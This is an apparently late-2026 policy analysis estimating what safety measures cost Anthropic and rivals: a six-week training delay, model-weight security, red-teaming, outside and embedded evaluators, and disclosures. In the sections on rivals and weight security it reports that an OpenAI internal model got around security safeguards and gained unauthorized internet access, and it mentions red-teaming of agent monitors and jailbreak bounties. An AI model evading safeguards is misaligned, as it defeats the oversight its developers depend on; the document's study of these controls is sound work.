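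Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security staff can use it immediately, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. Amodei wants a law that would set the wait at 60 to 90 days. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

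Anthropic loses little research time to the 14-day wait if each model is only slightly better at research than the one before. If a new model would make researchers 10% more productive, two weeks without it lose 1.4 days of work. With a new frontier model every ten weeks, that adds up to about a week a year. If the new model would make them 50% more productive, the loss is seven days per model, or about five weeks a year. The same wait therefore loses more work as AI does more of the research.

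### What six weeks could cost in sales

The delay formula adds the profit lost on new sales that the developer never recovers and the profit lost when existing customers leave. Anthropic's October run rate was about $1.6 billion a week. The estimates below assume that the new model would add $200 million a week in sales, the middle figure for Mythos, at a 50% margin.

| Case | Launch delay | Sales of the new model | Existing business | Lost profit |
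|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 weeks | All postponed | Nobody leaves | $3 million |
| Middle | 4 weeks | Half postponed, half lost | 1% leaves for six months | $410 million |
| High | 6 weeks | All lost | 5% leaves for a year | $2.7 billion |

In the low case, research during the delay recovers two of the six weeks, and $400 million in profit arrives a month late. At 10% annual interest, that costs about $3 million. In the high case, Anthropic never gets $600 million of profit on the new model, and it loses another $2.1 billion because rivals keep customers who had been spending $80 million a week. The total loss is about 3% of a year's revenue at the October rate.

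The loss could be larger if every later model also slipped by six weeks. Suppose Anthropic's growth depended entirely on new models, so it reached each level of revenue six weeks late. With revenue growing about 9% a month, its revenue would be about 11% lower at any given time, or $9 billion a year lower at October's rate. At the same margin, the lost profit would be $4.5 billion a year. This is more of a ceiling than an estimate, because some growth comes from customers who find new uses for models they already have.

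A model that began training in November couldn't go on general sale until Anthropic's misuse filters improved. If the filters would have held up the launch anyway, starting the training later loses no sales, so the costs of the release hold and the training delay shouldn't simply be added together. Anthropic may also save money by serving customers with chips it had reserved for pretraining instead of buying short-term capacity.

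Anthropic has accepted a longer delay before. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the technology was. Claude was its first product, so Anthropic had no existing customers to lose. A week's delay now puts far more revenue at risk, though the loss won't appear in its accounts until the new model would have launched. The company has given no launch date.

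### Why the rising share price proves little

Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). They kept rising through the rest of the week.

| 2026 | Share price | Change |
|---|---|---|
| November 19, close | just over $97 | 17% above the offer price |
| November 27, close | $91.88 | up about 11% on the day |
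| November 30, early trading | $98.85 | up about 8% |
| November 30, close | $106.45 | up 15.9% on the day |
| December 2, close | $111.78 | up 5% in two days |
| December 3 | $119.68 | up 7.1% on the day |

The December 3 price comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026), which called it a closing price but was published before trading ended.

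Anthropic's share price rose far too much on November 30 for the delay to be the whole explanation. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was worth more than $2 trillion at $111.50 a share, which implies about 18 billion shares. The rise therefore added at least $260 billion to Anthropic's value, nearly a hundred times the high estimate of what the delay will cost. If investors were reacting only to the delay, they thought it would benefit Anthropic, and its net cost was negative.

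The market's rise explains only a little of the 15.86% gain in Anthropic's shares. The Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45% that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). If Anthropic's shares tend to move 1.5 times as much as the index, the market accounts for about 2.2 percentage points of the gain, which leaves an abnormal return of 13.7%.

The news about cryptography is a more likely cause. Over the weekend, people in the industry had shared rumors that Anthropic had used AI to defeat encryption. Investors expected an announcement, according to a *New York Post* report cited in AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On November 30, four papers appeared on lattices, the mathematical structures behind much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic said an internal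 Claude research model had discovered the results. The internet company Cloudflare called the work theoretical and said it didn't affect systems in use, EconoTimes reported. Investors could still have taken it as evidence that Anthropic had a very capable model.

The opening price combines the effects of both pieces of news, because the market was closed while the rumors spread and traders first reacted to both at once on Monday morning. About half of the day's gain came after early trading, when the delay was no longer news.

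The shares were also moving sharply without any announcement of a delay. They had risen about 11% on the previous trading day and had fallen below the $83 offer price earlier that week. If their unexplained daily movements have a standard deviation of 8%, which is a guess after only six trading days, a one-day return has to reach about 16%, or two standard deviations, to stand out clearly, so 13.7% falls short. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares in the offering, or about 6% of the company (Anthropic, 2026). If most other shareholders couldn't yet sell, a modest rise in demand could have moved the price a lot.

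A longer period includes still more news. On December 2, Anthropic and several other technology companies called for faster adoption of encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Investors were also looking forward to Anthropic's possible entry into the Nasdaq-100, according to the German report *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026). Funds that track the index would then have to buy the shares.

The delay may still be worth more to Anthropic than it costs, because better security could prevent a theft and a more cautious launch could reduce the risk of another government suspension. But the rise in the shares does not prove this, since they would also have risen if the delay had lowered Anthropic's value by 2% and the cryptography news had raised it by 16%.

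### Half a lead, three days or $2 billion a day

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". He reasoned that the top American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese ones by more than six to twelve months. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead by Anthropic over its American rivals, and between 12% and 23% of a lead of six to twelve months over Chinese developers.

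In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the training delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because, in the model, Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits. Eli Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

The same group expects a larger effect from the 14-day wait, because it applies to every new frontier model. The group estimates that if Anthropic kept up the wait while AI was rapidly speeding up its own development, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days for every improved model would delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. These figures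 are medians from wide ranges. Lifland also favors pausing AI research as soon as possible, so a low estimate for the six-week delay supports the group's case for doing more.

A third figure comes from a fictional scenario posted on an online forum in April 2026. Members were discussing an imaginary news story in which Anthropic stopped training new models, and one of them sketched a version they found more realistic. In it, Anthropic has a two-month lead when it discovers that its newest model is dangerous and its usual safeguards are failing. The company loses perhaps $2 billion of its valuation a day as it tries to fix the problem. The writer didn't explain the number, which is about 0.5% of Anthropic's $380 billion valuation in February. At that rate, the company would lose $84 billion in six weeks.

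Investors would probably lower the price immediately, based on how long they expected the pause to last, rather than by a steady $2 billion a day. They would lower it again if the pause seemed likely to last longer. They would also worry about what Anthropic had discovered. In November, the company had reported no worrying discovery, kept all its products on sale and named a month for training to start.

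All three judgments could be right. If Anthropic loses six weeks and its rivals lose none, it can give up half its lead while the world gets dangerous AI only a few days later. A full pause after an alarming discovery could hurt Anthropic's share price far more than you would expect from either figure. How much safer the next model will be depends on what Anthropic does with the extra weeks.

### The commitment Anthropic dropped in February

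Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause, whatever its rivals did, if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic dropped the commitment because, Kaplan said, it made no sense to be bound alone while other developers pressed ahead.

The company made a similar argument in June, when it called for a way to coordinate a slowdown. The Irish Times (2026) reported that a pause by one company would be easier to arrange but would mainly change who was in the lead. Without coordination, the "least cautious" developers could catch up, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

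That argument also applies to the November delay, since Anthropic again acted alone. But the delay is much less risky for the company than the old commitment, because Anthropic chose when to start it and can resume training whenever it is satisfied. Under the old rule, a hard safety problem could have stopped training for much longer. Under the high-case assumptions, a six-month delay that drove away 20% of existing business for a year would cost about $11 billion in profit, four times as much as the six-week delay. The old commitment was also more useful to outsiders, who could point to a published rule if Anthropic broke it, whereas nothing obliges the company to delay the run after this one.

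Amodei presents the delay as a demonstration of the principles he wants Congress to turn into law. If Congress did, rivals would face similar delays and Anthropic would lose less ground to them. He still opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks a pause would show China that the United States was serious and give the two countries time to negotiate a joint slowdown.

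Amodei says that falling behind would reduce Anthropic's influence as well as its sales. He argues that a developer can raise standards across the industry more effectively when it leads, though he concedes that it can also do so from behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes up that concession and argues that Anthropic's pursuit of the lead also makes its rivals race harder. If he is right, a six-week delay may hurt Anthropic's business more than its mission.

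### Whether rivals have delayed training

OpenAI delayed training before Anthropic did, so it wasn't copying Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. The length of the delay is unclear, which makes its cost hard to estimate. But the episode shows that a second large developer will accept a delay after an alarming incident with one of its own models, even though both companies have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively.

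Other support for slowing down has mostly been statements. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's first essay on the subject within a day of its publication in September (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit outside evaluators, but didn't mention delaying any training (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). The Information reported in *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* that Altman later took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed. It expected developers to find it hard to agree on one. On the day Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

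Only a day earlier, as Constantin noted, Google DeepMind had credited AI self-improvement for Gemini's recent gains. By December 5 there was no public sign that it, xAI or Meta had delayed a training run for safety, but five days is too short to conclude that they won't. Developers also rarely publish their training schedules, so a rival could delay a run without outsiders knowing, or announce a safety delay when it was really waiting for chips.

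## Protecting model weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters or bans. Everyday measures against theft mostly take up staff time. The strongest ones, such as cutting research systems off from the internet, could slow research. Anthropic has been testing how much they would slow it but hasn't published a figure.

### What the measures cost

A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage, and the developer can't keep them offline because the model uses them to answer every request. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, lists 38 ways to steal them, from exploiting software flaws to bribing an employee.

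| Measure | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | Most staff use the model through software that never hands over the weights | Engineers to build the software; some experiments become awkward |
| Two-person approval | A colleague has to agree before an employee gets access | Interruptions for both people |
| Limits on outgoing data | The network caps how fast data can leave | Equipment; slower transfers of research files |
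| Approved software only | Laptops run only programs on a list | Waiting for approval of new tools |
| Hardened hardware | Special chips keep the weights encrypted even during use | New equipment, sometimes a redesigned data center |
| Insider checks | The company screens and monitors people in sensitive jobs | Specialist staff; harder hiring |
| Isolated research systems | Researchers work on a network with no internet connection | Slower research |

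Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes several of these measures, which are among more than 100 new controls. To get temporary access to the weights, an employee has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval.

Limits on how fast data can leave a network make model weights slower to steal because the files are so large. A thief with a 10-gigabit connection could copy 2 terabytes in about 27 minutes. At one megabyte per second, the same theft would take 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Customers' answers need little capacity, since a million answers of average length in Anthropic's 2025 sample come to about 2.4 gigabytes of text. Researchers who move large files would notice the limit more. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply. Some thought such limits very effective and easy to work with,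 while others thought they would do little except hamper legitimate work. In May 2025 Anthropic called its own limits preliminary and was still working toward ones low enough to make theft very difficult.

Specialist staff are probably the largest visible expense. Anthropic expected its new standard to require 5% to 10% of employees to work on security, and the actual share in May 2025 was 5.2%. In a company of 5,000 people, that share would be 260 employees. At $1 million each, they would cost $260 million a year, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's October 2026 run rate. Protecting weights accounts for only part of that cost.

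### RAND's five levels

RAND grouped security measures into five levels according to the attackers they should usually stop. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Widely available basic protections |
| SL2 | Skilled opportunists | Industry best practice throughout the company; fewer copies of the weights |
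| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights; eight independent layers |

RAND's benchmarks list security measures without pricing them, but they show cost and effort rising steeply with each level. RAND expects SL4 to require much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would slow work the most. Some insisted that only a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought such a drastic cut unnecessary or impractical.

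RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible at any price, and thought developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. IFP, a think tank, has since published a proposal for a national effort to get there. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to write down detailed requirements, calls for data-center standards that are "productivity-optimised", so it evidently treats lost productivity as a serious obstacle.

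Even excellent protection for weights doesn't protect a developer's other secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) examines the techniques and know-how that improve models, which an employee can sometimes reveal in a short conversation. A developer can protect this knowledge by sharing it with fewer employees, but then researchers learn less from one another.

### How Anthropic narrowed its standard

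Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard has a similar name to RAND's SL3 but covers fewer attackers. It is meant to stop most activist hackers, criminal groups, corporate spies and untargeted attacks by governments. It excludes government operations aimed specifically at Anthropic, on the grounds that models at this level wouldn't add much to what those attackers can already do.

On May 14, 2025, eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4 under the standard, Anthropic also excluded some employees from the attackers the standard had to protect against. In its log of changes to the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new one excluded anyone with lasting access to systems that process weights, such as an engineer whose job involved handling a model, and anyone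 who could request temporary access. The standard still covered theft by other employees, such as salespeople.

How much this change matters depends on how many employees could request access, and Anthropic didn't give a number. If most technical staff could, the exclusion was large. The exclusion may also have weakened the standard against outsiders, since criminals often break in with an employee's stolen login. Anthropic still required two-person approval for these employees, but RAND includes insiders at SL3, so a developer can meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic couldn't meet the broader standard before the launch.

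A bigger change came in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had required, at minimum, security against theft by states for any model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", and Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting that standard on its own. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic still commits to maintaining at least ASL-3 protections for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, whatever its competitors do.

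In November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its current policy. Its old policy defined the threshold differently, but under that policy the company might already have needed security against state hackers. Anthropic delayed its next training run partly to improve security, but did not promise to reach any of RAND's security levels before the run.

### What slower research costs

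If 1,000 researchers each lose 2% of their time to security procedures, the developer loses the work of 20 full-time researchers. If each researcher costs $1 million a year, that is $20 million a year. Two percent is about ten minutes of an eight-hour day, roughly as long as a researcher might wait for a colleague's approval once.

Slower research can cost much more. If research also slows by 2%, the developer falls about a week further behind each year. If a new model adds $200 million a week in sales at a 50% margin, as assumed in the estimates for Anthropic's training delay, launching a week late costs $100 million in profit, five times the payroll cost.

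| Time lost | Full-time posts | Payroll cost | Research lost each year | Lost profit if sales never recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | $5 million | 2 days | $26 million |
| 2% | 20 | $20 million | 1 week | $104 million |
| 10% | 100 | $100 million | 5 weeks | $520 million |
| 25% | 250 | $250 million | 3 months | $1.3 billion |

The last column is close to zero if customers only postpone their purchases, and higher if they leave for a rival. The lost time also accumulates. A developer that loses 10% of its time falls six weeks behind, the planned length of Anthropic's training delay, in about 14 months. At 2%, falling that far behind takes almost six years.

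However, research may not slow in proportion to the time researchers lose. Ten minutes spent getting approval may not delay an experiment that has to wait for chips anyway, but the loss is larger if the chips sit idle during the wait. A developer that spends $8 billion a year on research computing wastes $80 million if security procedures leave 1% of it unused.

Automation can reduce some of the inconvenience of security measures. In 2025, Anthropic added reviews for changes to sensitive code, used Claude to help with routine reviews, and reported no significant loss of engineering speed. The inconvenience of an isolated network is harder to reduce, because researchers lose direct access to online tools and outside code.

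Anthropic has tried to measure that loss. In February 2026 it proposed a small mock research environment to test how extreme security would affect productivity. In May it postponed the first phase so that staff could work on more urgent security improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments and was running work in them to measure the slowdown, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026). The company now plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", so it is evidently more optimistic, at least about running finished models. Its account of the project doesn't include the measurements, which would show which row of the table is most accurate for isolated research.

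### What outsiders can see

A thief who knows the limit on outgoing data can stay just below it, so developers keep such details private. Anthropic (2026) removes some details from the public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, partly to avoid informing attackers. Full-time employees, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company get the complete version. Developers don't have to list security budgets, or other safety spending, separately in securities filings.

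Nearly every large developer has promised to protect its weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found such promises in 11 of 12 published policies, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. OpenAI's policy, for example, promised suitable security for any model that posed a high risk before safeguards were applied. These commitments date from March 2025 or earlier and don't show which protections the companies have put in place.

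Rivals' positions on RAND's scale are even less clear. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker prefaced an estimate by saying that the information was "not publicly stated anywhere". The speaker also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, which would fall short of even SL2's centralized storage. OpenAI reported in September that an internal model had got around security safeguards. The incident shows a gap in the company's controls, but not how well the company protects weights from theft.

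It is therefore unclear whether rivals have adopted measures comparable to Anthropic's. Even if they have, they may not have copied Anthropic. Two-person approval and lists of approved software are established security practices, and every developer has a commercial reason to keep competitors from stealing its models.

### High cost or low visibility?

If cost is the main obstacle, we would expect developers to adopt the cheaper measures first and leave isolation and special hardware until later. Anthropic has roughly followed this order. It had two-person approval and software controls in place by May 2025 but was still testing isolated environments in October 2026. RAND's experts also thought many organizations already used many of the lower-level measures. Technical difficulty might partly explain the order, since some of the stronger measures weren't yet available to buy in 2024.

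Low visibility could also slow adoption. Amodei expects pressure from recruits and customers to spread good practices, but this works only if they can see the practices. Customers can tell when a filter blocks a question, but they can't see a limit on outgoing data. Security certifications help a little, because corporate buyers can ask any supplier about them. Anthropic holds several common ones, but they don't show that a company could stop a state's best hackers.

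High cost explains the slow progress toward SL4 and SL5 better than low visibility does. That level of protection slows a developer's research, while much of the benefit goes to the public, who would suffer if a hostile government or terrorist group misused a stolen model. Low visibility matters more for the cheaper measures, because a rival could have adopted all of them without any public sign, or neglected them without losing customers.

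Legislation could address both problems. In June, Amodei called for a law requiring strong weight security from every company developing advanced models, which would impose similar costs on Anthropic's rivals. The accompanying *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) classifies weight theft as a critical safety incident, which developers would have to report promptly. That would reveal the thefts developers detect, but a company with poor security might not notice a theft.

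## Testing, outside evaluators and staff time

Staff and prizes for testing a frontier model probably cost a large developer a few million dollars. Testing gets expensive when it delays a launch. Safety work also costs more than salaries when its staff would otherwise be building the next model. Anthropic has been moving more than 100 such people into safety work since the fall of 2026.

### What a developer does before a release

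A developer first tests what a new model could help someone do. Staff give it tasks in hacking, biology or AI research, often using a version that answers every request, because refusals would hide what the model can do. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked a panel of experts to try their own biology scenarios on such a version and score how much it helped, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Other testers, called red-teamers, attack the safeguards. Outside organizations run their own tests or review the developer's methods.

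Staff then have to write up the results. Anthropic publishes a system card with each new family of models and a risk report every three to six months. If ten people spend two months on each of three risk reports a year, the reports require the equivalent of five full-time staff, or $5 million a year at $1 million per person.

Computing for the tests can cost much less. Running 500 tasks ten times each, with $20 worth of tokens per run, costs $100,000. Some experiments need far more computing. To learn how dangerous its downloadable gpt-oss models could become, OpenAI retrained them the way an attacker might. Few organizations outside the big developers could have repeated the experiment, so OpenAI had outsiders review its methods over several weeks instead.

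### The price of red-teaming

Anthropic has published the hours that red-teamers spent testing its misuse classifiers, but not what the work would have cost at normal wages. The estimates here assume $150 an hour for a skilled outside tester.

| Test | Hours | Cost at $150 an hour | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bug bounty, 183 participants | More than 3,000 | $450,000 | Up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which nobody found |
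| Public demo in February 2025, 339 participants | About 3,700 | $555,000 | $55,000 paid |
| Later test of the cheaper classifiers | More than 1,700 | $255,000 | Up to $35,000 |

Bounties are cheaper than wages because the company pays only for success. In the public demo, Sharma and colleagues paid about $15 per hour of work, all of it to the four winning entries. The table leaves out the time Anthropic's own staff spent running the contests and checking the results.

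Finding a flaw takes longer as the safeguards improve. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, attacks that worked on every question took an average of 27 hours to find against the older classifiers. The only one red-teamers found against the next version took 100 hours. At $150 an hour, the labor cost of finding one such attack rose from about $4,000 to $15,000. Anthropic raised its top bounty partly to encourage people to look for these attacks.

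The number of hours spent testing is also only a rough guide to how thorough a test was. Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak in Anthropic's first cascade, but experts using automated tools outside the bounty program found one.

### Who pays outside evaluators

Some of the best-known outside testing costs developers almost nothing in fees. METR accepts model access and free tokens from companies but no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Its donors pay instead. In late 2025, METR (2025) said each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. It lists nine model evaluations for 2025. If one line of work produced nine a year on that budget, each would cost about $560,000. By August 2026, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates*.

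OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and some decline. It says payment never depends on the results.

Anthropic's deal with the consulting firm Accenture is much larger. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic's expected share averages $200 million a year, or about 0.25% of its October run rate. At $150 an hour, that would pay for more than 650 full-time evaluators, so the investment presumably also covers training, tools and computing.

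The deal also raises the question of how independent a paid evaluator can be. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code. Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator, but neither exists yet.

### How long testers get

Outside testers get anywhere from no time to more than 20 business days with a model before launch, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a group that tests whether models deceive their developers, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

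Developers have a strong commercial reason to keep these periods short. Anthropic could lose $100 million in profit by launching a week late, which is more than 200 times the estimated cost of the 3,000-hour bug bounty. Twenty business days is four weeks, at least a third of the ten to twelve weeks between Anthropic's recent launches. But outside testing doesn't reduce profit through delay if it happens while the company is still finishing its own checks.

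It isn't clear whether competition has made test periods shorter. Charnock and colleagues noted that some recent evaluators had more time and could read the model's reasoning, but still tended to get days rather than weeks. Outsiders would need access dates for a long series of models to separate the effect of competition from ordinary variation. A minor update needs less testing than a new generation of model, so a short test isn't always a sign of haste.

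Some work in 2026 lasted longer. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic. Later in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, each sent someone to do the same at OpenAI. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies. At $150 an hour, the labor would cost about $18,000 for the Anthropic project and $36,000 for the OpenAI one, which seems cheap. But these projects tested the companies' defenses, so they are little evidence of how long outsiders get with a model before its launch.

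### What European and Californian rules add

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, information and time, but doesn't define the word. The cost of compliance therefore depends heavily on how regulators interpret it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access that they believe match the code's terms.

| Level | What evaluators get | When it might suit |
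|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | They can question the model and read its answers, with minimal information about it | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, "the state of the art" | They also see some of the model's internal workings and get substantial information | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3, "more innovative" | They can examine the whole model and retrain it, with comprehensive information | Step changes in ability, or launches that depend on the results |

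AL1 requires little more than an account and someone to answer questions. AL3 could require secure rooms, background checks and new software, because an evaluator with that much access could leak or misuse the model. Charnock and colleagues point out that the few experts a company has in these safeguards may not have time to set them up.

California's SB 53 probably added less to Anthropic's costs than it would to a newcomer's. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other rules in December 2025, but it had published its own safety policy more than two years earlier and was already testing its models. If five people spent three months on the framework, it cost $1.25 million. A developer with no testing program would also have to build one. A $10 million program is about 0.01% of Anthropic's annualized revenue but 10% of revenue for a company with $100 million in sales.

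### Engineers who stop building models

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had indefinitely moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Nolan reports that most came from teams working on pretraining, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and inference (running finished models for customers). The company is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

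Anthropic hasn't published these employees' pay, so this range rests on assumed figures.

| Estimate | People moved | Full cost per person | Yearly payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 125 | $500,000 | $63 million |
| Middle | 150 | $1 million | $150 million |
| High | 200 | $2 million | $400 million |

Anthropic was already paying these people, so moving them adds nothing to its payroll unless it hires replacements. It does lose the work they would otherwise have done. As with time lost to security procedures, a 2% slowdown in research could cost about $104 million a year in profit and a 10% slowdown $520 million, well above the middle payroll estimate. If the inference engineers would have cut the cost of running the models by 1%, and Anthropic spends $10 billion a year on serving customers, it loses another $100 million a year.

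The lost work is probably worth more than what the staff are paid, because experienced people at a frontier developer are hard to replace at any salary. A new hire may need months to learn how the company trains its models. Nobody outside Anthropic can measure this loss, and Anthropic would have to guess how fast its research would have gone if the old teams had stayed in place.

The transfers may also bring in revenue. If the extra staff get Anthropic's misuse filters ready a week sooner, and only the filters are delaying a launch, the company can start selling a week earlier. The net cost could then be much smaller than the value of the lost research. Rivals may have made similar transfers, but companies seldom announce them.

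### Evaluators with an employee's access

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this approach misses dangers that arise earlier, while a company is training a model or using it internally, and reveals little about how the company reacts when something goes wrong.

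Embedded evaluators work inside the company with access close to an employee's. They can watch a model during training, follow decisions about it and talk to the people making them. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team this kind of access. Six METR employees got company equipment, workspace and internal tools, with access similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks.

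Six visitors don't take much staff time. If each needs five hours of employees' help a week, at $500 an hour, the cost is about $750,000 a year. Lawyers and security staff also have to review what the visitors may see and publish. Even if this review triples the cost, the total stays below $3 million.

The bigger risk is that secrets get out. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who learn why one developer's training works can unintentionally pass that knowledge on to another, and METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Evaluators may also be easier to hack than developers. In March 2026 attackers stole a METR key for using public models, and in May they tried to reach internal data through a part of its system that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

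Anthropic limits this risk by redacting evaluators' reports. It can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove information in categories agreed in advance, and it decides what belongs in them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could have helped other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on the missing evidence. The public therefore has to take more on trust, though METR's judgment is still better evidence than Anthropic's word alone.

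### OpenAI follows, with narrower access

Outside testing in general didn't spread from Anthropic. METR published an evaluation covering both GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, and it has since tested more of OpenAI's models than Anthropic's. In early 2026, Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a METR pilot that assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside the companies, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

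OpenAI does seem to have followed Anthropic in embedding evaluators. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Altman promised evaluators employee-level access on September 12 in response to Anthropic's pledge. On November 16, a month after Anthropic announced METR's access, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two groups that study how models work, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months. At $150 an hour, their labor is worth about $600,000.

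OpenAI's evaluators get less freedom than Altman promised. OpenAI gives them what it thinks each assessment needs, which can include source code, training data and unfinished models. If an employee tells Apollo something, such as that the company skipped a test, Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. But Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable.

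These terms still give evaluators more freedom than some of OpenAI's earlier ones. METR (2026) disclosed that when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report.

OpenAI's program counts as partial adoption because evaluators have begun a comparable practice with narrower access. Anthropic's example was probably not the only cause. OpenAI linked its program to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and didn't mention Altman's promise. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes September's commitments to employee-like access as coming from frontier companies generally. It is unclear whether Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI has let evaluators work inside the company.

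OpenAI accepted six embedded evaluators but kept tighter control over its secrets. The cost of embedding evaluators can explain this arrangement better than it explains the decision to take part. Hosting six people is cheap for a company with $50 billion in annualized revenue, while giving them full access to its research could expose secrets worth far more.

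## Low-cost disclosures, adopted and ignored

Some safety practices cost a developer little more than drafting and legal review. One of them, publishing a safety framework, spread from one company to twelve in 18 months. Others that cost even less, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy or promising to keep the weights of retired models, have hardly spread.

### Safety frameworks

A safety framework explains which abilities would make a model dangerous, how the developer will test for them and what safeguards it will add. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined them later. In August 2024, METR compared the frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere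 had also published frameworks.

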